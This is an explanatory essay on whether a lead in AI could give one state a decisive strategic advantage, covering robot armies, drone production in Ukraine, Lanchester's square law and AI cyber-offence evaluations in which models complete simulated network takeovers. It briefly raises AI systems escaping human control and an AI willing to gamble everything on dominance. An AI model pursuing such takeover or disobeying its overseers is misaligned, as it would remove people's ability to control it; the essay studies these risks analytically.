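# Robot Armies, Superhuman Hacking and the Fear of an AI Lead No One Can Close

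## The scenario and what a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Strategists and AI researchers now use it to discuss the fear that the first state or company with far more capable AI than anyone else could build robot armies and hacking systems that no rival could resist, and then stop every rival from catching up. Some who share this fear want their own side to gain the advantage first, while others want nobody to have it. Sceptics expect AI to spread among several powers, as most military technologies have, and doubt that any one of them could overcome the rest.

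### The scenario

The most influential recent version of this fear comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, would in effect employ billions of automated scientists and engineers. If it set them to military research, it could make a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. He expected "superhuman hacking" that could cripple much of an adversary's military force, "roboarmies", swarms of autonomous drones, and new weapons of mass destruction and defences against them.

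Aschenbrenner thought quantity would matter as well as quality. Once robots can do physical work, robot factories can multiply, and he thought it plausible that growth would then reach tens of percent a year. The leading country could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concluded that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved fast enough. In that faster case, he imagined that the leading country might not need to deploy its AI widely and could rely on hacking, smaller drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and advanced bioweapons. He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow these developments, but he claimed that a decisive military advantage requires no "godlike" advances.

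In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, restated much of the scenario in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one state's military had such an AI and no one else had its equal, Amodei wrote, other states would be about as outmatched as mice in a war with humans. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones controlled by the AI could be "an unbeatable army". The same AI could likely break into any computer system in the world.

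Aschenbrenner treats hacking as a weapon that shuts armies down, while Amodei discusses it mainly as a means of surveillance and sees some hope that cyber defence can keep up with attack. But Amodei thinks drones can counter drones, and defenders can hold off hackers, only if the defender has comparably powerful AI, so all countermeasures depend on who else has AI of that quality. Both men also see a danger that a ruler could turn a robotic force on his own population, because it needs few people to cooperate.

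Amodei added that he did not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood. He also wrote that such AI may pose the most serious national security threat in a century (Fortune, 2026). His company builds and sells this technology, so he is an interested party. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would hamper open AI models and so limit competition, and David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, has also accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. Amodei rejects the charge. His motives don't determine whether a drone swarm could beat an army, but they are a reason to treat the essay as a statement of the hypothesis and look elsewhere for evidence.

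### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) set out this reasoning long before the technology existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He compared a single machine with human intelligence in general and didn't discuss a second country with its own machine a few months behind.

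In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale traces how Good's idea developed. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised it in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that the intelligence explosion might take days or even hours. An explosion that fast would leave every other project far behind the first. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up. He named this a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014.

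Pimpale finds a close parallel in the early Cold War, when the United States could deliver atomic weapons and the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with its own. Both sides knew this would not last long. Several American hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower was horrified by the number of people it would kill. The United States let its monopoly end, whether or not it could have used it to conquer the world.

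### What the term covers

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An actor can meet this definition without ever using its advantages, but they must be enough to dominate the whole world. An actor that can crush one neighbour but not a distant great power falls short.

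The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the threshold changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from present and future attacks. A group that could kill most of humanity with a virus, but would die of it too, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

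Pimpale proposes a narrower test, which an actor passes if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. This is easier to check than "world domination", but it combines ability and will, which Bostrom kept separate. Pimpale combines them on the grounds that a weapon its owner would never use gives no real advantage. For example, a terrorist group might accept a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity, but a democracy would not. The drawback is that analysts can learn about an actor's ability from weapons tests but very little about its will, so a single verdict on both hides which one is in doubt.

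Four neighbouring ideas often get mixed up with this one.

A decisive military advantage is the narrower ability to defeat any rival's armed forces, including its nuclear forces, with losses the attacker would accept. Aschenbrenner mostly uses this term. A state could have such an advantage for two years and then lose it because others copied its weapons. During those two years it could win a war, but it might not be able to govern the world afterwards.

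Hegemony is weaker still. A hegemon leads an international order and gets its way more often than other states do, but those states keep their own armies and can refuse its demands. The United States after 1991 is the usual example. Throughout that period, Russia and China kept nuclear weapons that the US government could not safely ignore.

A market monopoly gives a firm revenue and bargaining power, but the firm is still subject to a state's laws and police. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to Grace's guide, thought a government would be considerably more likely to seize an economically dominant AI firm's assets than the firm would be to start taking the world's resources without serious consequences. Grace adds that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled its copies.

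Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. States could in principle form a singleton by agreement, without anyone first holding a decisive advantage, and an actor with such an advantage could choose not to form one. The opposite outcome is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable advanced AI and none can dominate the rest.

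### The argument in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief behind the scenario the "dominance doctrine" and set it out in three steps. Automated AI research gives the leader a lead that no one can close, the leader turns its AI into a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. Those steps contain several separate assumptions, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing. Split up, the argument runs:

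1. Advanced AI yields robot armies and hacking far beyond anything a rival has.
2. These defeat even rivals with nuclear weapons.
3. One actor has them long enough before the others to use them.
4. That actor can then keep the others from catching up.
5. It acts as one and chooses to dominate.

A robot army, in premise 1, means armed machines that find, choose and attack targets with little or no human labour, in large enough numbers to replace soldiers. Superhuman autonomous hacking means AI that plans and completes cyber operations unaided, better than the best human teams or at far greater scale. Few people deny that AI helps armies and hackers, but the premise requires a very large gap over the rival. The critics whom Pimpale summarises doubt that intelligence turns into weapons so readily. A new weapon may need a great deal of energy and slow physical experiments, may fit badly into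 existing forces, and may fail when first used in the field.

Nuclear weapons are the reason for premise 2. Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. It deters an attack only if leaders remain able and willing to order the strike, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage matters to the attacker. An attacker with superior AI would have to make at least one of those conditions fail.

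Premise 3 depends on two periods of time, the lead and the conversion time. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now, and the relevant leads in AI are months or a few years. Conversion time is how long it takes to build usable military or cyber force with a more capable AI model. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and conversion takes both sides three years. The follower will then have equally good AI for two and a half years before the leader's force is ready. The leader's force will be superior for only six months, and the follower will have had ample time to prepare for them.

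Premise 4 is that the lead becomes insurmountable, either because it keeps widening or because the leader stops followers from closing it. Amadori and colleagues describe both mechanisms. AI that does AI research could make a small lead grow by itself, and a state with overwhelming force could shut down foreign AI programmes by threat or attack. If the first mechanism works early enough, premise 3 becomes much easier to satisfy, because the window stays open.

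The last premise is that a government, the company that built its AI and the officers who command its drones would all work toward the same goal, and that the AI would obey them. Amadori and colleagues identify that obedience as the assumption that separates the dominance doctrine from the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence altogether. Whoever held the lead would also have to be willing to gamble on it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells Bostrom's argument that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an artificial system might not be.

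The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. But a large and sudden enough jump in AI would make the first four more likely together, so the true figure could be well above the product of the individual chances. Some dangers require fewer premises. Amodei points out that if several powers had comparable AI and none could overpower the others, each could still use it to repress its own people.

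Christiano objects that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. When a reader of Grace's guide replied that nobody needs to outproduce the world to beat its armies, Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But his figures depend heavily on the team's initial size. By the same calculation, an actor with $100 billion, the scale of the training clusters that Aschenbrenner expected within a few years, would need a hundredfold rise, and a state that already produced a fifth of the world's output would match all the others combined by quadrupling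 its own. The objection is therefore much stronger against a start-up or a band of conspirators than against a great power.

### The Gulf War as a test

To show what a technological lead can do, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. By his account, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against such positions, but the coalition barely matched the Iraqis. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's dead at 292 and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000, with 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner credits the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and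 in dust storms.

These are Aschenbrenner's figures, and the number of Iraqi dead has been in dispute since the war. His range implies about 68 to 171 Iraqi deaths for each coalition death, which is lopsided even at the low end. The 100 hours, however, exclude more than five weeks of bombing before the ground attack.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood* that technology alone cannot explain the result of the Gulf War. In his account, the coalition's advanced weapons did so much damage because the Iraqis lacked skill. They prepared their positions badly and failed to warn their main forces of the attack, and the coalition's well-trained crews could exploit those mistakes far more with advanced weapons than with older ones. A skilled army facing the same equipment would have lost far fewer men and inflicted more losses on the coalition. AI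 might give the leading side superb tactical skill as well as its machines, which would answer part of Biddle's objection. But Iraqi incompetence is half of his explanation, and AI would not make the other side incompetent.

Even on Aschenbrenner's reading, the war falls well short of Bostrom's definition. The coalition beat one country, for a limited purpose, and left Saddam Hussein in power. It also didn't keep the rest of the world from catching up, as other states later acquired their own precision weapons and drones. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war provides no evidence about premise 2. It does support a modest form of premise 1, that a large enough gap in equipment can make numbers count for little against an opponent who handles his forces badly.

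Applying the 1991 example to AI also requires converting years of AI lead into years of military progress. A century of military progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so a lead of two or three years in AI would match the coalition's 20 to 30 years. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim about leads of "a year or two or three", at least at the upper end, but not his claim about months. For a three-month lead to equal even 20 years, military technology would have to advance 80 years in each calendar year, and those advances would have to be in equipment already in the field, as the coalition's were. The short-lead version of the scenario must therefore rest on hacking and other weapons that need little manufacturing, and the tank battles of 1991 provide no evidence about those.

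## Robot armies

The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 had better machines than its enemy, but it still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to operate them. A robot army would do without most of those soldiers, so its machines must be both autonomous and numerous. A thousand drones that each need a pilot don't qualify, however deadly, and neither do a dozen fully autonomous ones. A robot army must also need less labour to load, repair, transport and build its machines, since an army that replaced its infantry with mechanics would still depend on recruits.

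### Degrees of autonomy

A person flies a remotely piloted drone through a radio link or a thin optical fibre that unspools behind it, and picks the target from the drone's video. The main drone in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits. After visiting Ukraine, the defence analyst Paul Scharre reported in a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that most drones on both sides were remotely piloted and depended completely on the link to their operators.

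Terminal guidance removes that dependence for the last part of the flight. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes how this works in Ukraine. The operator flies the drone towards the target while it is still out of range of Russian jammers, then hands control to a computer vision model, which locks onto the pixels that show the target and steers the drone into it. A person still chooses what to attack. Expensive weapons have had this "pixel-lock" since the 1970s, but now small, mass-produced drones can carry it too.

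Other weapons choose their own targets. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Narrow examples have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives on radars that switch on, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Both look for one distinctive kind of signal in places where few civilians produce it. Telling a soldier from a farmer in a ruined village is much harder, and a robot army would need machines that can do it, unless its commanders didn't care whether they killed civilians.

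A force could also automate its own manufacture and repair, so that robots dig the ore, make the parts, assemble the weapons and fix the damaged ones. No country has anything like this, and it appears only in forecasts such as Situational Awareness.

Human control in Ukraine is therefore shrinking but has not disappeared. Charles Ferguson writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that Ukrainian forces use AI to identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones. People still mostly decide what to strike. There is already a political dispute in the United States over how long they will continue to do so. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's Claude model without the company's guardrails, while Amodei warned against weapons that would choose whom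 to kill on their own.

### What an army gains without soldiers

An army of machines can grow as fast as factories can build them. Ferguson, repeating Ukrainian claims, puts Russia's losses at 35,000 soldiers a month and its recruitment at about 29,000. A government with a robot army would have to replace machines instead of soldiers, and it would not have to answer to soldiers' families for its losses. It also would not need soldiers who agree to obey, which affects who could use such a force to seize power. Machines also improve without a crew, because they can be small, fast and disposable when they don't have to carry people, keep them fairly safe and bring them home.

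Machines could also coordinate faster than people. Ferguson argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI could respond in time to an attack by 10,000 drones. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book on military AI, Scharre uses the term "singularity" in warfare for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. A side that waited for human approval would respond more slowly, so each side would have a reason to stop waiting. But faster decisions would shorten only part of an attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, however fast its software is.

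The best public displays of mass drone coordination are Chinese light shows. Ferguson notes that some have used more than 30,000 drones at once. Software can therefore coordinate tens of thousands of aircraft, but in these shows the drones follow a prepared script, have good communications and don't come under fire.

Automated factories would add the most, because a leader could use a better AI model to make more weapons without first training workers. This gain is also the most speculative, and it depends on the wider claim that automated industry can grow explosively.

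### Numbers against quality

In January 2026, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. Burdette and colleagues (2026) ask how AI would shift four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call their work a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment, and they draw on history and simple models because AI-run armies have not yet fought each other.

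The study finds that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage over small numbers of very advanced weapons, though the advanced weapons would keep important roles. This finding is based on a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the First World War, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes.

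Suppose A machines fight B machines, and every machine can aim at any machine on the other side. Each machine in the first force destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each machine in the second at a rate *b*. The losses are then

dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −bB.

Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by aA makes both right-hand sides equal to −abAB, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength equals the quality of its individual fighters times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

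A force three times as large can therefore offset a ninefold advantage in quality, since 1 × 3² = 9 × 1². RAND takes this ratio from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. ScienceBlog's modern example has 300 superb autonomous fighters facing 950 simple drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference.

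In the model, one fighter destroys opponents at nine times the rate one drone does. ScienceBlog wrongly describes this as the fighters killing nine enemies for every loss. At that ratio, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose about 106 of their own. In the modeled battle, the drones lose 646 aircraft and destroy 300 fighters, a ratio of only about two to one, because there are so many drones.

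The law gives cheaper weapons a large advantage. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as each robot to break even.

The RAND paper suggests that nine to one is probably about as large a quality advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent of similar standing. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage would reply that the opponent no longer has similar standing once the leader has superintelligence. Even so, under the square law, a hundredfold advantage in quality is worth only a tenfold advantage in numbers. But one side may have both advantages. A force with nine times the quality and three times the numbers has 81 times the strength, and in the model it wipes out its enemy while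 losing less than one percent of its own machines. Aschenbrenner has something close to this in mind.

The law fails under several ordinary conditions. If the machines can't all reach the fight at once, as in a narrow pass, the battle becomes a series of duels and strength is only quality times number. A side then needs nine times as many machines to match an enemy whose machines are nine times as good. The same is true when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. If one side can strike from beyond the other's range, *b* falls to zero and no number of machines will help the outranged side. A jammer or microwave weapon that disables many drones at once breaks the assumption that each shot destroys one machine.

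Another reason one-way drones fit the equations badly is that the equations assume survivors keep shooting, whereas an FPV drone is destroyed when it hits its first target. A million of them are therefore closer to a stock of ammunition than to an army of a million. The equations also leave out surprise, retreat and reinforcement. In a 2004 paper, the analysts Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted them to daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and none of the basic Lanchester laws matched the data well.

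### What the factories produce

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what masses of drones can do. Ukraine's defence minister said the armed forces would receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). They also received nearly 15,000 ground robots, three times as many as in 2024.

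Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary widely because they measure different things, such as planned production and capacity. In January a deputy defence minister announced a plan to build more than seven million drones, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). Ukraine's security council claimed that over 160 companies had the combined capacity to build more than eight million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). President Zelensky has spoken of ten million drones. The independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* give lower figures of about four million air and sea drones in 2025 and five to six million in 2026.

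The lower estimate is safer, because Ukrainian officials who quote large numbers are often also asking for money. The 20 million drones in Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine could produce 20 million drones in 2026, says Defense Minister* depended on allies paying for them. Supply is growing, though. In October 2026 the ministry said that deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold on the year before, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) adds that FPV contracts already exceeded those for all of 2025 by 54 percent. If the procurement agency's 2025 contracts were close to the 2.4 million FPV drones it supplied that year, the 2026 contracts would cover about 3.7 million, which fits a total of five or six million better than one of ten million.

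TechRadar, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reports that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. That estimate may be too low, but if it is right, Ukraine makes roughly three to five times as many. Under the square law, if both sides' drones were equally good, Ukraine would have nine to 25 times Russia's strength, enough to have ended the war.

Events in Ukraine have been less dramatic. Ferguson writes that Russia can no longer advance and may be losing territory. He cites more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025 and attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones. The Ukrainian security council attributes a smaller share, about 60 percent of losses, to FPV drones. Russian troops have adapted by dispersing. In *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), UA.News quotes a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament who says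 that assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. A count of drones also leaves out Russia's artillery, glide bombs and missiles.

Drones have been much better at stopping an advance than at making one. To conquer a country, an army has to take and hold ground. The machines for that are ground robots, and Ukraine received about one of them for every 200 FPV drones in 2025. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in uncrewed systems and too little in large numbers of troops. Both armies in Ukraine still need infantry, so the war supports this argument for now, but it can't show what better robots would do.

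The United States is far behind in drone numbers. Its "drone dominance" plan of December 2025 aims for 300,000 military drones by 2027, which Ferguson estimates is about a twentieth of Ukraine's production. The Pentagon has also been buying drones from Ukraine, and UA.News reports an additional order for 1,320 FPV drones under the same programme.

Estimates of China's drone output conflict. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to build eight to 15 million drones in 2026, while TechRadar puts output at about two million a year, most of them simple civilian models. Both figures can't be right unless they cover very different things. Whatever the true total, China dominates the world's commercial drone industry and could convert part of it to military use.

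The strongest AI companies and the most drone factories are therefore in different countries. Ferguson says that, nuclear weapons aside, military power will depend on manufacturing capacity, AI, training data, and the ability of governments and armed forces to reorganise themselves. He thinks China is the most obvious beneficiary, although it lacks battlefield data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

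Analysts also disagree on whether cheap drones help the strong or the weak. Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its adversaries, and that the United States first experienced this in the war with Iran. Ferguson calls the idea that drones inherently favour smaller countries "flatly wrong". He expects early drone warfare to consolidate as the internet industry did, with huge forces that depend on data centres only major powers can afford. He thinks the United States did badly against Iran because it had failed to modernise. So far the evidence favours Scharre, since Ferguson relies on an analogy and on how the United States might have fought with drones it didn't have. But Ferguson is describing a later stage of drone warfare, which is also when the scenario of AI dominance is set.

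### A million drones and a billion

Drone prices vary with range, payload and electronics, so the calculations below use assumed prices of $500 for a simple FPV drone and $5,000 for one with the sensors and processor needed to find its own targets.

| Assumed price per drone | One million drones | One billion drones |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 million | $500 billion |
| $5,000 | $5 billion | $5 trillion |

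The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion and the world's at about $2.7 trillion. Dozens of states could afford a million drones even at $5,000 each, a total of $5 billion. A billion drones would cost about half the annual American military budget at $500 each, and nearly twice the world's annual military spending at $5,000 each. These totals exclude factories, storage, launchers and transport.

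Output is a tighter limit than money. At five to six million drones a year, Ukraine builds a million in about two months but would need at least 167 years to build a billion. At 15 million a year, the top of Ferguson's range for China, it would take 67 years. If Ukrainian output instead rose 2.5-fold every year, as FPV deliveries did in 2025, it would reach a billion a year in five to six years. At the 50 percent growth that TechRadar reports for 2026, it would take more than twelve. Aschenbrenner's "billions of drones" would therefore need either robot factories or many years of wartime growth, which would take longer than most AI leads are expected to last.

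A million drones is less than it sounds. Ukraine made 800,000 successful strikes in 2025 and produced an estimated four million drones, or about one hit for every five drones built, although some of those drones were probably still in storage at year's end. At that rate, a million drones would yield about 200,000 hits, slightly more than the 180,000 targets Ukraine claims to have struck in May 2026 alone.

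A leader could try to save up a large force before using it. According to ScienceBlog, RAND notes that robotic aircraft need no pilot training, so an army could store them for years like missiles. But Ferguson says that product cycles in Ukraine now last weeks. Software updates could keep part of a stockpile current, though they would not replace a radio that the enemy has learned to jam.

### Hiding, command and the first mover

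RAND expects the contest between hiding and finding to stay open, even though AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals far faster than analysts can. An army could use AI to continuously plan deception, such as sending out decoys, faking radio traffic, moving troops while no satellite is overhead, and occasionally revealing a real unit to add to the confusion. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, had already proposed such "fog of war machines" with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

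According to ScienceBlog, the study also notes that combining data from many sensors into one coherent picture is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of objects grows. It adds that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. The second point is stronger, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an attacker with plenty of cheap drones may only need an approximate answer, since it can waste some of them on decoys. An attacker with superior AI could also send out more sensors to gather some of the missing information. Deception still raises the number of weapons the attacker needs.

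The RAND study reaches a similar conclusion about command. It expects mission command to survive, even if a single brilliant AI general could lead a robot army. Under mission command, senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI would make both better at thinking, but it wouldn't give either one the other's knowledge, especially when the enemy is jamming the links between them.

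The study warns the United States against using AI to reinforce its existing way of fighting in the hope of an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. It advises the government to assume that opponents will be sophisticated and will adapt, and to spend on mass and deception. ScienceBlog reports that the study also concludes that the advantage might go to the side that reorganises best, even if the other side has the cleverer algorithm.

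This is good advice for a contest between two powers with comparable AI, which is the case the study mainly considers. The study doesn't test what would happen if only one side had superintelligence. Someone who believes in that scenario could accept nearly all of the study and reply that it assumes a capable opponent who adapts, and that a large enough lead would leave no such opponent.

### Jamming, batteries, supply chains and counter-drones

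Jamming is the oldest defence against drones and still one of the cheapest. It cuts a remotely piloted drone off from its operator. Pixel-lock and optical fibres already partly get around it, and a drone that chose its own targets would need no link at all while it attacked. But if a drone relies on its own camera, smoke can blind it, and camouflage and dummy targets can fool it. Drones in a swarm also need to communicate to coordinate, and an enemy can jam those signals. Better AI would probably weaken jamming more than it weakens deception.

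Batteries are harder to improve with software. Small electric drones carry little energy, which limits their range. The Ukrainian deputy minister described a strike zone 20 kilometres deep, which he hoped to extend to 100. That range is useful along a front line but far too short to cross an ocean. Ukraine's long-range drones have hit targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, but they are larger and cost more. A power that wanted to defeat every rival would have to carry its small drones close to each of them, on ships, aircraft or trucks that an enemy can find and destroy. It could smuggle some in beforehand, as Ukraine did in its 2025 raid on Russian air bases, but an army of drones would be much harder to hide than a few truckloads.

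A billion drones with four rotors each would need four billion motors and a billion batteries. Much of the present supply comes through China, and a rival that makes the parts can stop selling them before the buyer is ready to attack. Ukraine's security council says the country has localised its production of components, so wartime pressure can reduce such dependence, but this took Ukraine years, with an enemy already on its territory. An AI leader might design cheaper motors or substitutes for scarce materials, but somebody would still have to build the mines, refineries and factories.

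Cheap interceptors may be an attacker's most awkward problem, because the defender can mass-produce weapons too. Ukraine has developed several, including the Octopus, which British factories are due to build in the thousands. Ferguson describes "drone walls" that combine thousands of reconnaissance, detection and attack drones with electronic warfare. If an interceptor costs about as much as the drone it destroys, the defender can hold on by spending roughly as much as the attacker. Amodei argues that such a defence works only if the defender's AI is comparable. He has a point, since an attacker with better software could steer drones around interceptors that fly predictably. But nets, guns and concrete shelters don't need good software, and they still protect many targets against small warheads.

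*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the broader objection that commercial AI succeeds where institutions make the problem orderly, and that war may not offer those conditions because each side tries to make it complex and uncertain for the other. Ambitious plans for military automation have disappointed people since the Cold War for this reason. Ukraine weakens the argument somewhat, since its engineers have used battlefield data to develop new software and drones within weeks. But they could learn from fighting at the front, while an AI leader that built its robot army in secret would have only simulations and exercises. It would meet many of the enemy's countermeasures for the first time when it attacked.

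After that day, the speed of adaptation would matter as much as the size of the original lead. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems and countermeasures faster and in greater numbers, American forces' windows of superiority will shrink as a campaign goes on. Superhuman AI might reverse this by designing a response to each countermeasure in hours. The leader would then have a new design every day, but its factories would still need weeks to retool.

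## Superhuman autonomous hacking

A developer whose AI model can break into networks can run thousands of copies of it the same day, without having to build a factory. Hacking is therefore the most plausible way to turn a lead of a few months into usable force.

People use "AI hacking" for four abilities that would give a state very different amounts of power:

- Partial automation: AI does some of the work in an attack, such as searching for flaws, while people plan the attack and connect the pieces.
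- Autonomous operation: AI receives a goal and carries out a long attack from start to finish without human help.
- Superhuman hacking: AI outdoes the best human teams in skill or in scale.
- Military paralysis: AI disables a rival's armed forces at a moment the attacker chooses, for long enough to decide a war.

The scenario requires the ability to paralyze a rival's military. A state could have the other three abilities and still lack this one, because it also depends on how the rival has built its forces and how quickly they recover.

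### What models have done in tests

There is plenty of evidence that hacking can be partly automated. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 86 percent of the flaws, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and patched 68 percent, according to *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's five authors have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, or for Cisco, which sells network security. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, some of them in code that older automated tools had already searched for millions of processor hours. Models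 therefore beat the older tools, but these figures don't show whether they beat the best human researchers.

The best public tests of autonomous operation come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

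In May a later checkpoint (a newer saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could partly be luck. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. The improvement might also require only a small change in the model's skill, because small gains in reliability add up over a long operation. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise the completion rate from 30 to 60 percent.

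More computing power also makes models better at hacking. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, and they saw no plateau. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of the same model.

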